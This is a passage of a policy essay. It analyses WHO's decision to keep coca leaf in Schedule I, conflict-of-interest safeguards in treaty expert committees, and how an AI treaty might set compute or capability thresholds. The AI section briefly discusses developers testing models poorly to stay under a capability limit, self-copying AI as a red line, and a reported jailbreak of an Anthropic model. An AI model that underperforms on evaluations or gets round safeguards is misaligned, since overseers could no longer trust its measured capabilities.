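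The experts accepted that chewing coca leaf and drinking coca tea do not seem to pose a particularly serious risk to public health, although they thought the safety of long-term use was poorly documented. They still recommended Schedule I. They wrote that cocaine is simple and profitable to extract from the leaf, that countries had reported a 34% rise in cocaine production in 2023, and that looser controls "could pose an especially serious risk to public health", as Busby reports in *World Health Organization Won’t Ease Coca Leaf Ban*. They added that some countries already exempt traditional use.

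Most of the published criticism comes from organisations that campaign for drug law reform. The fullest critique is *Coca review denouement*, by Jelsma of the Transnational Institute (TNI) and Walsh of the Washington Office on Latin America, a human rights group. TNI has supported coca growers for decades, as it explains in *WHO Critical Review of Coca Leaf A Comprehensive Overview*. The International Drug Policy Consortium (IDPC), a network of more than 190 groups, protested on behalf of itself and 56 other organisations in *A critical failure of a system still mired in the past* (2025). Governments also have interests in the outcome. Bolivia would like to export coca products, and the United States said before the decision that delisting would "only reward the narcoterrorists".

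### What "convertible" means

The conversion rule in the 1961 convention covers even a harmless substance if people can convert it into a listed drug. Making morphine from thebaine, another compound in the opium poppy, changes the molecule, whereas soaking coca leaves in a solvent only separates out cocaine that the plant has already made. The dispute is over whether this separation counts as conversion.

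WHO bases its case on its 2010 guidance, which counts a substance as convertible if the ease and yield of the process make it "practicable and profitable for a clandestine manufacturer to transform" it into a controlled drug. Deus Mubangizi, the WHO director responsible for the review, defended this reading at a meeting in Vienna in December 2025. According to CND Blog's *Interactive dialogue on the WHO ECDD recommendations following the critical review* (2025), he said that any process of transformation counts and that the convention does not use "convertible" in a chemist's sense. He also argued that, in the spirit of the treaty, governments should control anything people can easily turn into something dangerous.

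Jelsma and Walsh reply that "transform" adds nothing, because the French and Spanish versions of the treaty already use that verb where the English has "convertible". They point out that the guidance itself introduces the rule as a way to control precursors. The substances listed under the rule so far are thebaine, some precursors of the synthetic opioids methadone and pethidine, and other coca alkaloids that a chemist can turn into cocaine. All of these need a chemical change, whereas the reviewers had described making cocaine from the leaf as a "physical separation process".

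The treaty does not define the word, and both readings fit it. Past practice favours the critics, though some of their comparisons are weaker than they look. They note that WHO never used ease of extraction to recommend listing khat or kratom, two other leaves that people chew. But neither leaf could have met the 1961 test under any reading, because the active compounds in khat come under the 1971 convention, which has no rule on convertible substances, and those in kratom are not under international control. Poppy straw, the dried remains of the opium poppy, is a better example because people extract morphine from it, and morphine is in the same schedule as cocaine. WHO's experts reviewed poppy straw without using the argument about ease of extraction.

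### The sum with the tea bags

WHO's guidance also requires the process to be profitable. Jelsma and Walsh calculate that making one kilogram of cocaine would take about 700,000 bags of coca tea. The tea would cost almost $90,000 at Colombian shop prices and at least twice as much in Europe, where a kilogram of cocaine sells wholesale for about $20,000.

The critics do not show their working, but their number is close to one that follows from Bolivia's dossier. In Colombia, a tonne of fresh leaves yields 1.45 kilograms of cocaine, so one kilogram takes about 690 kilograms of leaves, enough to fill 690,000 one-gram bags. But tea bags contain dried leaf, which weighs much less than fresh leaf, so the critics' total is too high if they calculated it this way.

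A better estimate starts with the cocaine content of dried leaf, which WHO's researchers put at 0.11% to 1.02% by weight. According to Bolivia's dossier, even experienced makers recover at most 70% of it. A one-gram bag of leaf with 0.75% cocaine, about the level in Colombian varieties, contains 7.5 milligrams, of which a maker could recover at most 5.25. Making one kilogram of cocaine would therefore take at least 190,000 bags. The table shows the same calculation for other strengths, using the critics' prices of about 13 cents a bag in Colombia and 26 cents in Europe.

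| Cocaine in the dried leaf | One-gram bags per kilogram of cocaine | Cost of tea in Colombia | Cost of tea in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11% (weakest) | 1,300,000 | $167,000 | $334,000 |
| 0.63% (Bolivian average) | 227,000 | $29,000 | $58,000 |
| 0.75% (Colombian varieties) | 190,000 | $24,000 | $49,000 |
| 1.02% (strongest) | 140,000 | $18,000 | $36,000 |

The critics' total is therefore probably three or four times too high for ordinary leaf, but they are still right about tea. Even with the strongest leaf, a European trafficker would spend $36,000 on tea bags to make $20,000 worth of cocaine, before paying for solvents and labour. A Colombian trafficker could buy leaves from a farmer instead.

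The result could be different for leaf sold in bulk. If dried leaf contains 0.75% cocaine, making a kilogram of the drug takes about 190 kilograms of leaf, so a maker in Europe could pay up to $105 a kilogram for the leaf and break even, leaving aside other costs. Coca tea in bags costs about $260 a kilogram there, but an importer buying leaf by the sack would probably pay far less. The result therefore depends largely on whether governments would still control bulk shipments after a delisting.

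### Would delisting loosen the controls?

Jelsma and Walsh argue that taking coca leaf off the schedules would not end controls on it. Separate articles of the 1961 convention require governments to license coca growers and to control wholesale trade, imports and exports. The 1988 convention makes it a crime to grow coca for illegal cocaine. In 1973 Adolphe Lande, who wrote the official commentaries on the 1961 and 1971 treaties, concluded that if governments took cannabis off the schedules, they would still have to control its production as strictly as that of opium, but could allow it for any purpose. Jelsma and Walsh say the same would hold for coca.

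Another reform group, the European Coalition for Just and Effective Drug Policies, told the experts that delisting would change little except the terminology. In its view, the treaty applies Schedule I controls to coca leaf even if the leaf is not on the schedule. The two groups disagree about whether delisting would legalise ordinary use, but both expect the controls against diversion to remain. According to Jelsma and Walsh, WHO's committee never explained which controls would disappear.

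At the Vienna meeting a participant, Andres Lopez, asked what evidence showed that Schedule I had prevented cocaine production, which had grown hugely in the sixty years since the listing. Mubangizi answered that cultivation and production were rising together, so this was no time to remove controls, and that WHO could not drop a control just because governments were failing to enforce it. He has a point, because production might have grown even faster without the listing, but the rise is not evidence that the listing works. If a fall in production would show that controls work and a rise shows that governments need more of them, no production figure could support delisting.

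WHO's answer on traditional use has limits too. Mubangizi said a country can recognise coca as a traditional medicine and allow it under the present rules. Bolivia allows coca chewing through a formal reservation, which it obtained by rejoining the convention in 2013 over objections from the United States and several EU members. The reservation covers only Bolivia's domestic market, and Andean migrants in Europe still face prosecution for bringing leaves with them.

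### No vote on coca, a close one on cannabis

WHO had recommended no change to the listing of coca leaf, so governments had nothing to vote on when the Commission on Narcotic Drugs met in March 2026. WHO nevertheless wrote afterwards that the commission had "confirmed" the need to keep the leaf in Schedule I.

Without a vote, nobody was left to consider Indigenous peoples' rights. WHO's staff had declined to do so on the grounds that its mandate was scientific. In 2024 Mubangizi said that governments could weigh human rights when they voted, but Walsh and Jelsma pointed out before the decision that there would be no vote if WHO advised no change. IDPC's *WHO upholds coca leaf ban, defying evidence and ignoring Indigenous rights* (2025) suggested an appeal to the UN Economic and Social Council that might trigger a vote. That looks doubtful, because the treaty provides for appeals against the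 commission's decisions, and here the commission made no decision.

In 2019 WHO recommended several changes to the control of cannabis, including removing cannabis and its resin from Schedule IV, the strictest schedule. In December 2020 the commission accepted that change by 27 votes to 25, with one abstention. If one supporter had voted against it, the vote would have tied and the change would have failed.

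The vote recognised that cannabis has medical uses, but its practical effect was modest because cannabis is still in Schedule I, and the treaty still limits it to medicine and science. Delisting coca would have gone much further, and Jelsma and Walsh say WHO had made no such recommendation since the 1961 convention took effect. They suspect the committee wanted to avoid a political row. The United States, France and Peru had spoken publicly against a change, but that does not show that they swayed the experts. Mubangizi said the recommendation had the full consensus of the committee.

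### Why removal is harder than listing

One sufficient ground is enough to list a substance, so those who want it removed must defeat every ground that could justify control. If there are two independent grounds and a review has a 70% chance of overturning each, it has only a 49% chance of overturning both. With coca, the researchers undermined the old claim of addiction, but the experts kept the listing on the ground that their predecessors had introduced in 1992 without a full review.

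The voting rules add to the imbalance, because adding or removing a substance requires a recommendation and a majority, while keeping an old listing requires neither. Governments that would have struggled to defend the rulings of the 1950s in a debate did not have to vote for them again.

The controls also make it harder to gather evidence against them. The treaty permits research, but scientists often cannot obtain the leaves, according to Busby. Mubangizi said that many of the papers WHO received were commentaries, and that some of the studies were too weak statistically to be robust evidence of medical benefit. WHO now encourages more research, which could establish medical uses. But on WHO's reading of "convertible", such research could not overturn its main reason for the listing, because even a harmless leaf would still contain cocaine.

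Peru's condition is even harder to meet. No study can prove a plant harmless, because a larger or longer study might still find harm. Researchers can only show that any harm is probably smaller than a stated amount, and Peru did not specify an amount.

Some of this caution is reasonable. If a legal market led farmers to plant much more coca, governments would have trouble reversing the expansion. A low bar for removal would also help producers, who have lobbied for weaker drug schedules since 1931. These risks justify demanding good evidence before removing a substance, but not a test that no evidence about its effects could pass.

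### Who should judge

According to Jelsma, none of the fourteen experts came from the Andean region or had special expertise on coca. Jelsma and Walsh say that WHO's staff deliberately left such people out in case they had preconceived opinions, though only these critics report that motive.

If WHO did exclude experts for having a view on coca, the history of the listing gives it a good excuse. Fonda and Wolff both had firm opinions about coca chewers before they assessed the evidence, and their work helped put the leaf in Schedule I. But almost anyone who has studied coca for years has a view on whether it belongs there, so excluding everyone with a view also excludes most of the people who know the subject.

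WHO's solution was to have specialists write the review and non-specialists judge it. This seems to have worked for the health questions, since the committee largely accepted the researchers' findings. But the decision depended on the meaning of a word in a treaty, which neither pharmacologists nor coca specialists are trained to interpret. The committee relied for this on WHO's lawyers and on advisers from two other UN bodies, the Office on Drugs and Crime and the International Narcotics Control Board.

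In 1994 the Board called for a scientific review of coca's status, but in its report for 2007 it asked Bolivia and Peru to consider banning coca chewing and coca tea. Its representatives attended the closed meeting as observers. The UN human rights office, which had urged the experts to respect Indigenous peoples' rights, spoke at the public session, but Jelsma and Walsh say WHO rejected the idea of giving it an observer's seat.

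## Protecting expert committees from interested parties

Most bodies that advise on control lists now have written rules on conflicts of interest, and most of those rules are about money. Disclosing shares and salaries might have revealed that a scientist was on a manufacturer's payroll, but it would not have revealed the opinions about coca chewers that Fonda and Wolff held before they assessed the leaf.

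### The form the Stockholm committee uses

Members of the Stockholm Convention's expert committee sign a declaration of interests before they start work and update it every year. The convention's *Rules of procedure for preventing and dealing with conflicts of interest* cover the interests of the expert, the expert's partner and the unit where the expert works. Patents and shares count if currently held. Jobs, consultancies, paid research and grants from an interested company count if they fall within the past four years, and so do talks about a future job. Ties to a competitor also count, since it can benefit from a listing.

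On the original form, which governments later revised, experts list the company's name and the kind of tie, but not amounts, so a small lecture fee can look much like a large consultancy. Because of the four-year limit, a chemist who spent twenty years at a pesticide company and left five years ago can truthfully answer no to the question about past employment. The last question covers anything else that could affect the expert's objectivity, but the expert decides what to include.

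Experts give their conflict-of-interest forms to the government that nominated them, which passes them to the convention's secretariat. The rules give governments "primary responsibility" for preventing conflicts. This works tolerably well when the conflict involves a company, but badly when the government itself has a stake. An official from a country that manufactures a pesticide may have nothing to declare, because the form is mainly about ties to commercial entities. When the members from India and China questioned the case against chlorpyrifos, nobody would have been able to learn from their forms whether trade played a part.

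If the secretariat doubts a nominee, it can refer the matter to the Bureau, the small group of officers whom governments elect to run their conference. The Bureau can only make a recommendation, and a government that disagrees can take the case to the full conference. Removing a sitting member is slow because only the conference can suspend them, at its next session. The committee meets every autumn and the conference every two years, so a conflict of interest that surfaced in summer 2025 could have lasted through two committee meetings before governments could act in April 2027. The rules also forbid members from taking improper advantage of their office after they leave, but set no waiting period before they can join a company.

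### The gene drive emails

A gene drive is a genetic change that an organism passes to more of its offspring than ordinary inheritance would allow, so it can spread through a wild population. Some researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. In December 2016, 170 campaign groups asked governments in the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty on protecting living nature, for a moratorium on developing and releasing gene drives. The convention had an expert group on synthetic biology and ran an online forum to collect views from scientists and others.

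A year later, a day before the expert group met in Montreal, the biosafety activist Edward Hammond, who had resigned from the group, published a large set of emails. He had used American freedom of information law to get them from Todd Kuiken, a researcher at North Carolina State University who was still a member.

According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2017), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, a public relations firm called Emerging Ag covertly organised scientists to take part in the forum. One message was about the need to "fight back against gene drive moratorium proponents". Three members of the expert group helped to coordinate the effort, and the campaigners said these members had not declared their employers' financial interests in gene drives. Friends of the Earth's *Military Revealed as Top Funder of Gene Drives* reported that the firm received a grant of over $1.6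 million from the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation and recruited more than 65 experts.

The people accused gave a different account in *Is there really a covert manipulation of U.N. discussions* (Cohen, 2017). Kuiken said that anyone could apply to join the forum, so nobody could influence it covertly, and that he saw nothing wrong with inviting scientists he knew. Robert Friedman of the J. Craig Venter Institute, another member of the expert group, pointed out that the other side was also very well organised, since 170 groups had signed the same appeal. Isabelle Coche of Emerging Ag said the Gates contract began only in August 2017. Before that, the firm had organised scientists for Target Malaria, a research consortium that the same foundation funds. "Everybody coordinates," she said. An editorial in *Nature* called the emails mostly mundane and the campaigners' presentation of them unfair.

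Hammond's best reply was his objection to a back office that assessed each forum posting and told scientists when to answer and what to say. Kuiken's point about open access does not address this objection. Readers of the forum could not have distinguished independent replies from organised ones, so the number of voices on one side was a poor guide to scientific opinion. The same is true of postings that campaigners coordinate. However, neither account shows that a scientist wrote something they did not believe, or that the campaign changed the expert group's conclusion.

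The charge about undeclared interests is weakened because Kuiken and his colleagues seem to have had no conflict-of-interest procedure to break. Governments took a decision on conflicts of interest in the convention's expert groups the following year, and Intellectual Property Watch (2018) described it as the convention's first.

### What governments adopted in 2018

After the emails came out, Corporate Europe Observatory and other groups wrote to the head of the convention's secretariat asking for rules. Governments were commenting on a draft by the summer and approved it at Sharm el-Sheikh in November 2018. The timing suggests that the emails helped bring the rules about, though the text does not mention gene drives.

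The new rules would not have covered the forum where the dispute arose either, because the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Procedure for avoiding or managing conflicts of interest in expert groups* (2018) applies only to members of technical expert groups. The Third World Network, another campaign group, argued at the conference for extending the rules to online forums, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Conflict of interest policy and caution on gene drives*.

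Under the procedure, a conflict is a current circumstance that could lead a reasonable person to doubt an expert's objectivity, or that could give someone an unfair advantage. A strongly held view from which the expert does not stand to gain is only a "bias", which is allowed. Without this distinction, the convention would exclude most people who know a subject, much as critics say WHO did when it chose its committee on coca. But the distinction favours campaigners over companies, because a campaigner who wants a ban usually has only a bias, even though a campaign group can gain donations and standing from winning.

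Different bodies also draw the distinction differently. The Stockholm form treats company-funded research as a possible conflict to be declared. Goozner (2006), describing American law on advisory panels in *Credibility of Scientists*, counted research funding among the sources of bias. The biodiversity form covers financial interests and gives private research support as an example. It is less clear about public money, and the US military's research agency was reportedly a large funder of gene drive research.

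The secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity reviewed the procedure's results in its *Report on the implementation of the procedure for avoiding or managing conflicts* (2024). By then it had used the procedure for eight expert groups and, exceptionally, four informal ones, and had encountered at least four cases of possible conflicts of interest. In two, nominees declared interests that the secretariat considered a possible conflict, and they were not selected. In a third, members of an advisory group stepped aside from particular topics.

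In the fourth and most instructive case, a nominee to the group on risk assessment left an affiliation with an organisation off the form. The organisation ran a research project on the group's subject, and the nomination letter mentioned it, but the nominee still got a seat. A civil society organisation then requested information, received a copy of the form and complained together with others. The group's chair worked out an arrangement with the expert and the critics.

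The nominees who lost a place were those who had filled in the form candidly, and outsiders pointed out the omission. The secretariat acknowledged that it cannot check whether a declaration is complete and that some nominations arrived without a form.

### Who may read a declaration

The complaint was possible because anyone may request a biodiversity expert's form, apart from contact details and any private information that the secretariat agrees to remove. Campaigners could not have obtained a Stockholm committee member's declaration. According to the Stockholm Convention, the secretariat keeps those declarations and shows them only to the conference, its Bureau and its subsidiary bodies.

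Other bodies also differ in how much of their experts' declarations of interests they make public. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, keeps its declaration forms confidential. WHO collects declarations privately and usually summarises the relevant ones in the meeting's report. The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates drugs for the EU, posts its experts' declarations on its website.

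Good scientists may refuse unpaid committee work if strangers can read about their finances, and may write less on a public disclosure form. But the people most likely to notice a missing entry are former colleagues, rivals, journalists and campaigners, who can't see a confidential form.

Published declarations also let critics examine a whole committee at once. Between 2012 and 2017, Corporate Europe Observatory reported that many panel members at the European Food Safety Authority had financial ties to industry. The authority tightened its rules afterwards, though *Chemical Food Safety in Europe Under the Spotlight* notes that people still disagree about how well the rules work.

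### Experts who know too much to exclude

An expert with a conflict of interest may also be the only person who knows how factories use a chemical. The technical panel of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on substances that damage the ozone layer, therefore uses degrees of recusal. It can exclude a member from both the discussion and the decision, or from the decision only. Even a fully recused member may answer colleagues' questions.

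A member with a conflict of interest who joins the discussion can still sway the outcome, because members of a committee that works by consensus exert most of their influence by persuading others before any vote. Recusal also applies to one topic at a time, but some choices affect many topics. A member who steps aside for one pesticide can still help decide how generously the committee interprets "sufficiently persistent" for another, and that interpretation will be a precedent when the committee reviews the first pesticide again.

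The biodiversity procedure lets an expert with a conflict of interest serve as a full member if the group cannot get the expertise elsewhere. The Bureau must balance the interests in the group, details of the conflict must be available to the public on request, and the expert must try to be objective or step aside. The balance requirement is a doubtful safeguard because neither a company consultant nor an opponent of the company is disinterested, though they may catch each other's mistakes.

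The IPCC has a similar exception for people who can make a unique contribution. *Conflicts of Interest in the Assessment of Chemicals, Waste, and Pollution* (Schäffer, Groh and colleagues, 2023) reports criticism of the IPCC for including authors from industry, and proposes letting people with conflicts observe such work but not write the reports.

Observer status of this kind lets interested parties give information without judging it. The Stockholm committee already treats companies and campaigners this way. Inhaler makers could tell it how much of a chemical they use, and IPEN could argue against exemptions, but neither helped decide the recommendation. Barrow and Conrad (2005), in *Assessing the Reliability and Credibility of Industry Science and Scientists*, argued that officials should judge a study by its quality rather than by who paid for it. Barrow worked for Dow Chemical and Conrad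 for the American chemical industry's association. Observer status is compatible with their view because a committee can use a company's data without giving the company a vote.

However, it does not oblige the company to present unfavourable data, and observers often face little scrutiny. According to the Third World Network, developed countries at the UN climate talks in May 2016 objected to any reference to conflicts of interest among observers, and the final conclusions left it out.

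### Checking the work

Publishing the evidence file is a safeguard that does not depend on people honestly disclosing their financial interests. Anyone who read the chlorpyrifos file could spot the misleading average for the Arctic grayling, regardless of who had compiled the table.

Publishing the papers a committee has read does not protect it from interested parties if the studies have hidden authors. According to *Unveiling chemical industry secrets*, a review of research on internal company documents, Monsanto ghostwrote an important part of the literature on the safety of its glyphosate weedkillers and cultivated a network of supposedly independent experts. A committee could publish every paper it had read and still not know who wrote them. It would also not see studies that a company never released.

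Audits address a different weakness, which is that nobody verifies the declaration forms. In 2012 the European Court of Auditors examined four EU agencies, including the medicines agency, and concluded that none managed conflicts of interest adequately. The UN-backed biodiversity science panel, IPBES, has something closer to an internal check, a standing committee that evaluates declarations and reports to governments at every session.

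Auditing need not be expensive. If an auditor checked a random fifth of the forms each year and spotted every false one among them, a member who hid the same tie for four years would have a 59% chance of being caught (1 − 0.8⁴). The chance would be lower if the auditor could see only public records.

### The chemicals panel

In 2022 governments decided to create a scientific panel on chemicals, waste and pollution, modelled roughly on the IPCC. It will advise governments but will not list anything itself. Its mandate required it to be able to deal with conflicts of interest and to "safeguard commercially sensitive information", according to Geneva Environment Network's *Procedures for Addressing Conflicts of Interest* (2023). The two aims are hard to combine because producers keep much of the safety data on chemicals private.

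Schäffer and colleagues wrote their study while governments were negotiating the panel's design. They describe tactics companies have used to create doubt, such as exaggerating small flaws in a study, choosing favourable data and hiding who paid for research. They reject the argument that the industry needs a place on the panel because it has the data. They recommend strict conflict-of-interest rules, observer status for people with conflicts, and an independent auditor to check both compliance and whether the panel's reports present the evidence fairly.

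The auditor is the boldest and least developed of these ideas. Somebody has to choose the auditor, and interested parties would have good reason to influence a person with authority to judge the content of a scientific report. The study also focuses on economic gain, and treats a post in a campaign group as an ordinary interest rather than a conflict of interest. It therefore offers more protection against producers than against campaigners or ministries.

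Governments founded the panel in June 2025, but it has not adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. At its first plenary, in February 2026, members agreed on only 12 of 50 rules of procedure and could not adopt an agenda (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 2–6 February 2026*, 2026). Two delegations wanted the option of holding meetings in private. One proposal would have let observers speak only if two thirds of the members agreed. If the biodiversity convention had shut out observers in this way, the complaint about the risk assessment group might never have arisen.

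Parts of the draft policy are still disputed. IPEN's *Quick Views on the First Plenary of the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel* (2026) lists several, including whether to ask experts about their ties over the past four years or only their current ones. Another disputed passage would require experts to disclose an interest "only if significant and relevant", which would let them decide which interests matter before any reviewer saw them. IPEN also wants governments to keep a rule that private contributions to the panel may not exceed public ones, and to drop a proposed procedure for protecting commercial secrets. Neither the IPCC nor IPBES has such a procedure.

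Because the panel decides substantive matters by consensus, a single member could probably block the policy. In October 2026, members met in Bangkok to continue discussing the rules of procedure. The interim secretariat has scheduled a briefing on the outcome for 14 December, according to Geneva Environment Network's *Briefing on the Outcome of the Informal Technical Meeting*. The plenary has not yet resumed.

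### Do the rules change decisions?

There is little measured evidence that such procedures protect expert committees from interested parties. The biodiversity secretariat called its procedure "highly useful", but it was assessing its own work, and it counted cases without comparing the expert groups' advice before and after 2018.

A better measurement comes from national drug regulation. Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns*, studied the committees that advised the US Food and Drug Administration on drugs from 2001 to 2004. Members disclosed conflicts at 73% of the meetings, and very few stepped aside. The researchers found a weak link between some kinds of conflict and how members voted. Excluding every member with a conflict would not have changed the overall result of any vote studied.

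This does not show that conflicts are harmless, because the researchers could remove a member's vote from the count but not the effect of what that member had said to persuade the others. They also had no information about undisclosed ties.

Treaty committees would be harder to study because they make few decisions. If stricter rules reduced the share of items a committee recommends from 80% to 60%, a researcher would need about 80 decisions under each set of rules to have a four-in-five chance of detecting even that large a change. The Stockholm committee has recommended fewer than 30 chemicals in about twenty years. It has also had conflict-of-interest rules from the beginning, so there is no earlier period to compare.

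The case for these safeguards therefore rests mainly on reasoning about which failures each one can stop, as listed in the table. The audit entries assume an auditor from outside the body.

| Safeguard | Failure it stops | Failure it misses | A body that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of interests | An honest expert with a financial tie takes a seat unnoticed | False or missing entries, older ties, a government's own stake | Stockholm Convention's committee |
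| Public access to declarations | An omission that outsiders could recognise stays hidden | Ties that no outsider knows about | European Medicines Agency |
| Exclusion or suspension | Someone with a known conflict helps to decide | Conflicts that surface between sessions; loss of scarce expertise | Stockholm Convention's committee |
| Recusal | A member decides on a matter that affects their own income | Influence in discussion and on precedents | Montreal Protocol's technical panel |
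| Observer status | An interested party gets a vote in return for its data | Withheld data and well-funded lobbying | Stockholm Convention's committee |
| Published evidence file | Weak or misreported figures pass without challenge | Ghostwritten and unpublished studies | Stockholm Convention's committee |
| Independent audit | A body does not follow its own rules | A biased judgement that breaks no rule; an auditor who is not independent | EU agencies |

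## Deciding what an AI agreement would list

No binding international list of AI models or capabilities exists. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention, the first binding treaty on AI, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not list particular systems. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes efforts to agree on limits for the most advanced models as still at a very early stage.

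Drafters of such limits must choose a trigger, the fact about a model that makes the limits apply. For a drug, the trigger is a chemical formula, which any competent laboratory can check. For an AI model, the candidates are the amount of computation used to train it, the abilities it shows in tests, its name, and a score for how well it predicts text. A good trigger would track the danger closely, be easy to measure, and be hard to game. Each candidate is weak on at least one of these points.

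### Counting the calculations

Developers train a language model by having it predict a vast amount of text, one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. After each batch of predictions, the computer adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out the correction. Engineers therefore estimate the total as

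training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Training it would take an estimated 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵, operations. That is slightly above the 10²⁵ operations beyond which the EU's AI Act counts a general-purpose model as a systemic risk (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*).

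Then somebody finds a training method that is twice as efficient. The next model needs only 6 × 10²⁴ operations and falls below the threshold, although it can do everything the first one could.

Such improvements are routine. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the model in the example would fall below the EU's threshold in about two months, and an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take 10²⁴ in about two years.

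Compute is still the most popular trigger, mainly for practical reasons. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, which come from a few manufacturers and use a lot of electricity, so inspectors have something to look for. Developers also know before a training run roughly how many operations it will take. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models by their capabilities, but point out that nobody can confidently predict these before training.

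There is much less agreement on where to set the threshold. In the proposals for international agreements that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, thresholds vary ten-thousandfold, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. An executive order by President Biden, since revoked, and a California bill that the governor vetoed both set the threshold higher, at 10²⁶. Some proposals have several thresholds, much as a drug treaty has several schedules. One would leave development above 10²³ operations to a joint international laboratory and ban it entirely above 2.5 × 10²⁵.

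A compute threshold also needs rules for counting. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Counting only the parameters in use gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ training operations, which is close to the figure Scher and colleagues use and about a third of the EU's threshold. Counting all the parameters gives 6 × 10²⁵, six times the EU's threshold. The first method correctly measures the work the chips do, but a treaty would have to specify that method.

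Drafters also disagree about whether to count only the computing used in initial training, or pretraining, or to include what comes after it. Developers now put a lot of computing into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and into letting models reason at length before they reply. Scher and colleagues count every process that changes a model's parameters, which excludes reasoning at the time of use. They also guard against developers shrinking the total by using less precise arithmetic.

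Training compute may not track danger well. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would therefore have missed most of one leading company's models in a year of rapid progress. A threshold of 10²⁵ might have caught more of them.

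A developer can stay under a compute limit without deceiving anyone, by training just below it and putting the resources it saves into better data or longer reasoning. For similar reasons, Finke accepts that a cap on compute would not stop AI from improving.

Scher and colleagues try to close the gap by also restricting research. In any training run above 10²² operations, they would let developers use only approved techniques. Unlike a drug schedule, which leaves unnamed substances legal, this list would forbid any method it didn't name. That makes it much harder to evade, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone with a new idea, including one that would make models safer.

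### Abilities and red lines

A capability threshold applies to what a model can do, regardless of how its developer built it. Finke gives three examples: an AI that can copy itself without human help, one that can do a large share of today's mental work, and one that can carry out cyberattacks at a specified level. Other lists add deception, persuasion and help with acquiring weapons.

Supporters of the firmest limits call them red lines, meaning that nobody should cross them whatever the benefits. Chinese and Western scientists proposed several at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval.

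Some red lines are impossible to test in time. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans artificial superintelligence, which it defines as any AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A test that confirmed this ability would come too late to be of use. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who breaks its compute limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence. In practice, it relies on the compute limits to identify violations, and the ban on superintelligence is the reason for having those limits.

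To set a testable threshold, the treaty would have to specify the task, the tools and human help allowed, and the pass mark. For example, it might limit how much a model can help people make biological weapons. A model that cannot answer biology questions is probably safe in this respect, but one that can may still be no use to a beginner in a laboratory. The researcher Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues summarise, suggests starting from a result that would persuade policymakers and the public. One example is the result of a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. Such a trial would be slow and expensive, and a developer could release several new models before the results came in.

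Quicker tests leave more doubt. METR, a group in California that evaluates AI models, measures the longest programming task a model can complete, based on how long the task would take a human. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. If a treaty had set its limit at 24 hours, nobody could have told from this estimate whether the model exceeded it.

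Companies already set capability thresholds for themselves, and there is a dispute over whether one has been crossed. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that brings about a "dramatic acceleration" in AI research. METR investigated the company with unusually deep access and estimated that its models' capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report and the policy that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Outsiders cannot fully check her conclusion because some of the findings behind METR's conclusions were redacted. A treaty would need someone other than the developer to rule on such cases, with access to the unredacted findings.

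Companies normally want high test scores because they help sell models. Under a capability threshold, a company whose model was near the limit would want a low score, and it could get one by testing the model without useful tools or with clumsy instructions. Independent testers reduce this risk if they have enough access to the model and enough skill to get its best performance.

Another weakness of capability thresholds is that a test shows an ability only once the model has it, so they are better suited to controlling a model's release than its creation. To detect abilities earlier, Scholefield and colleagues propose that government testers examine a model at intervals during development.

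### Two models controlled by name

The United States tried the simplest trigger in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a restricted version of Mythos 5, a more powerful model that the company had kept from the general public because of the model's hacking ability. Three days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of both models to every country and to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the order the government's most significant step yet to restrict advanced AI. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

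This was a national measure, but it resembled a listing because it named particular items and required a licence for them. It skipped most of the steps that a treaty would require.

Reuters saw the letter, and its report appears in The Straits Times as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He relied partly on a 2018 law that allows controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, a power the department had never used before. Export lawyers doubted that the law applied, because customers use these models over the internet and nothing is shipped abroad.

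Almost everything known about the evidence comes from Anthropic, which was losing business. The company said the letter gave no specific details and that officials had described a single jailbreak, or way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* quotes Anthropic's complaint that the government had given "only" verbal evidence. The method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said this had turned up minor flaws that other public models could also find. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

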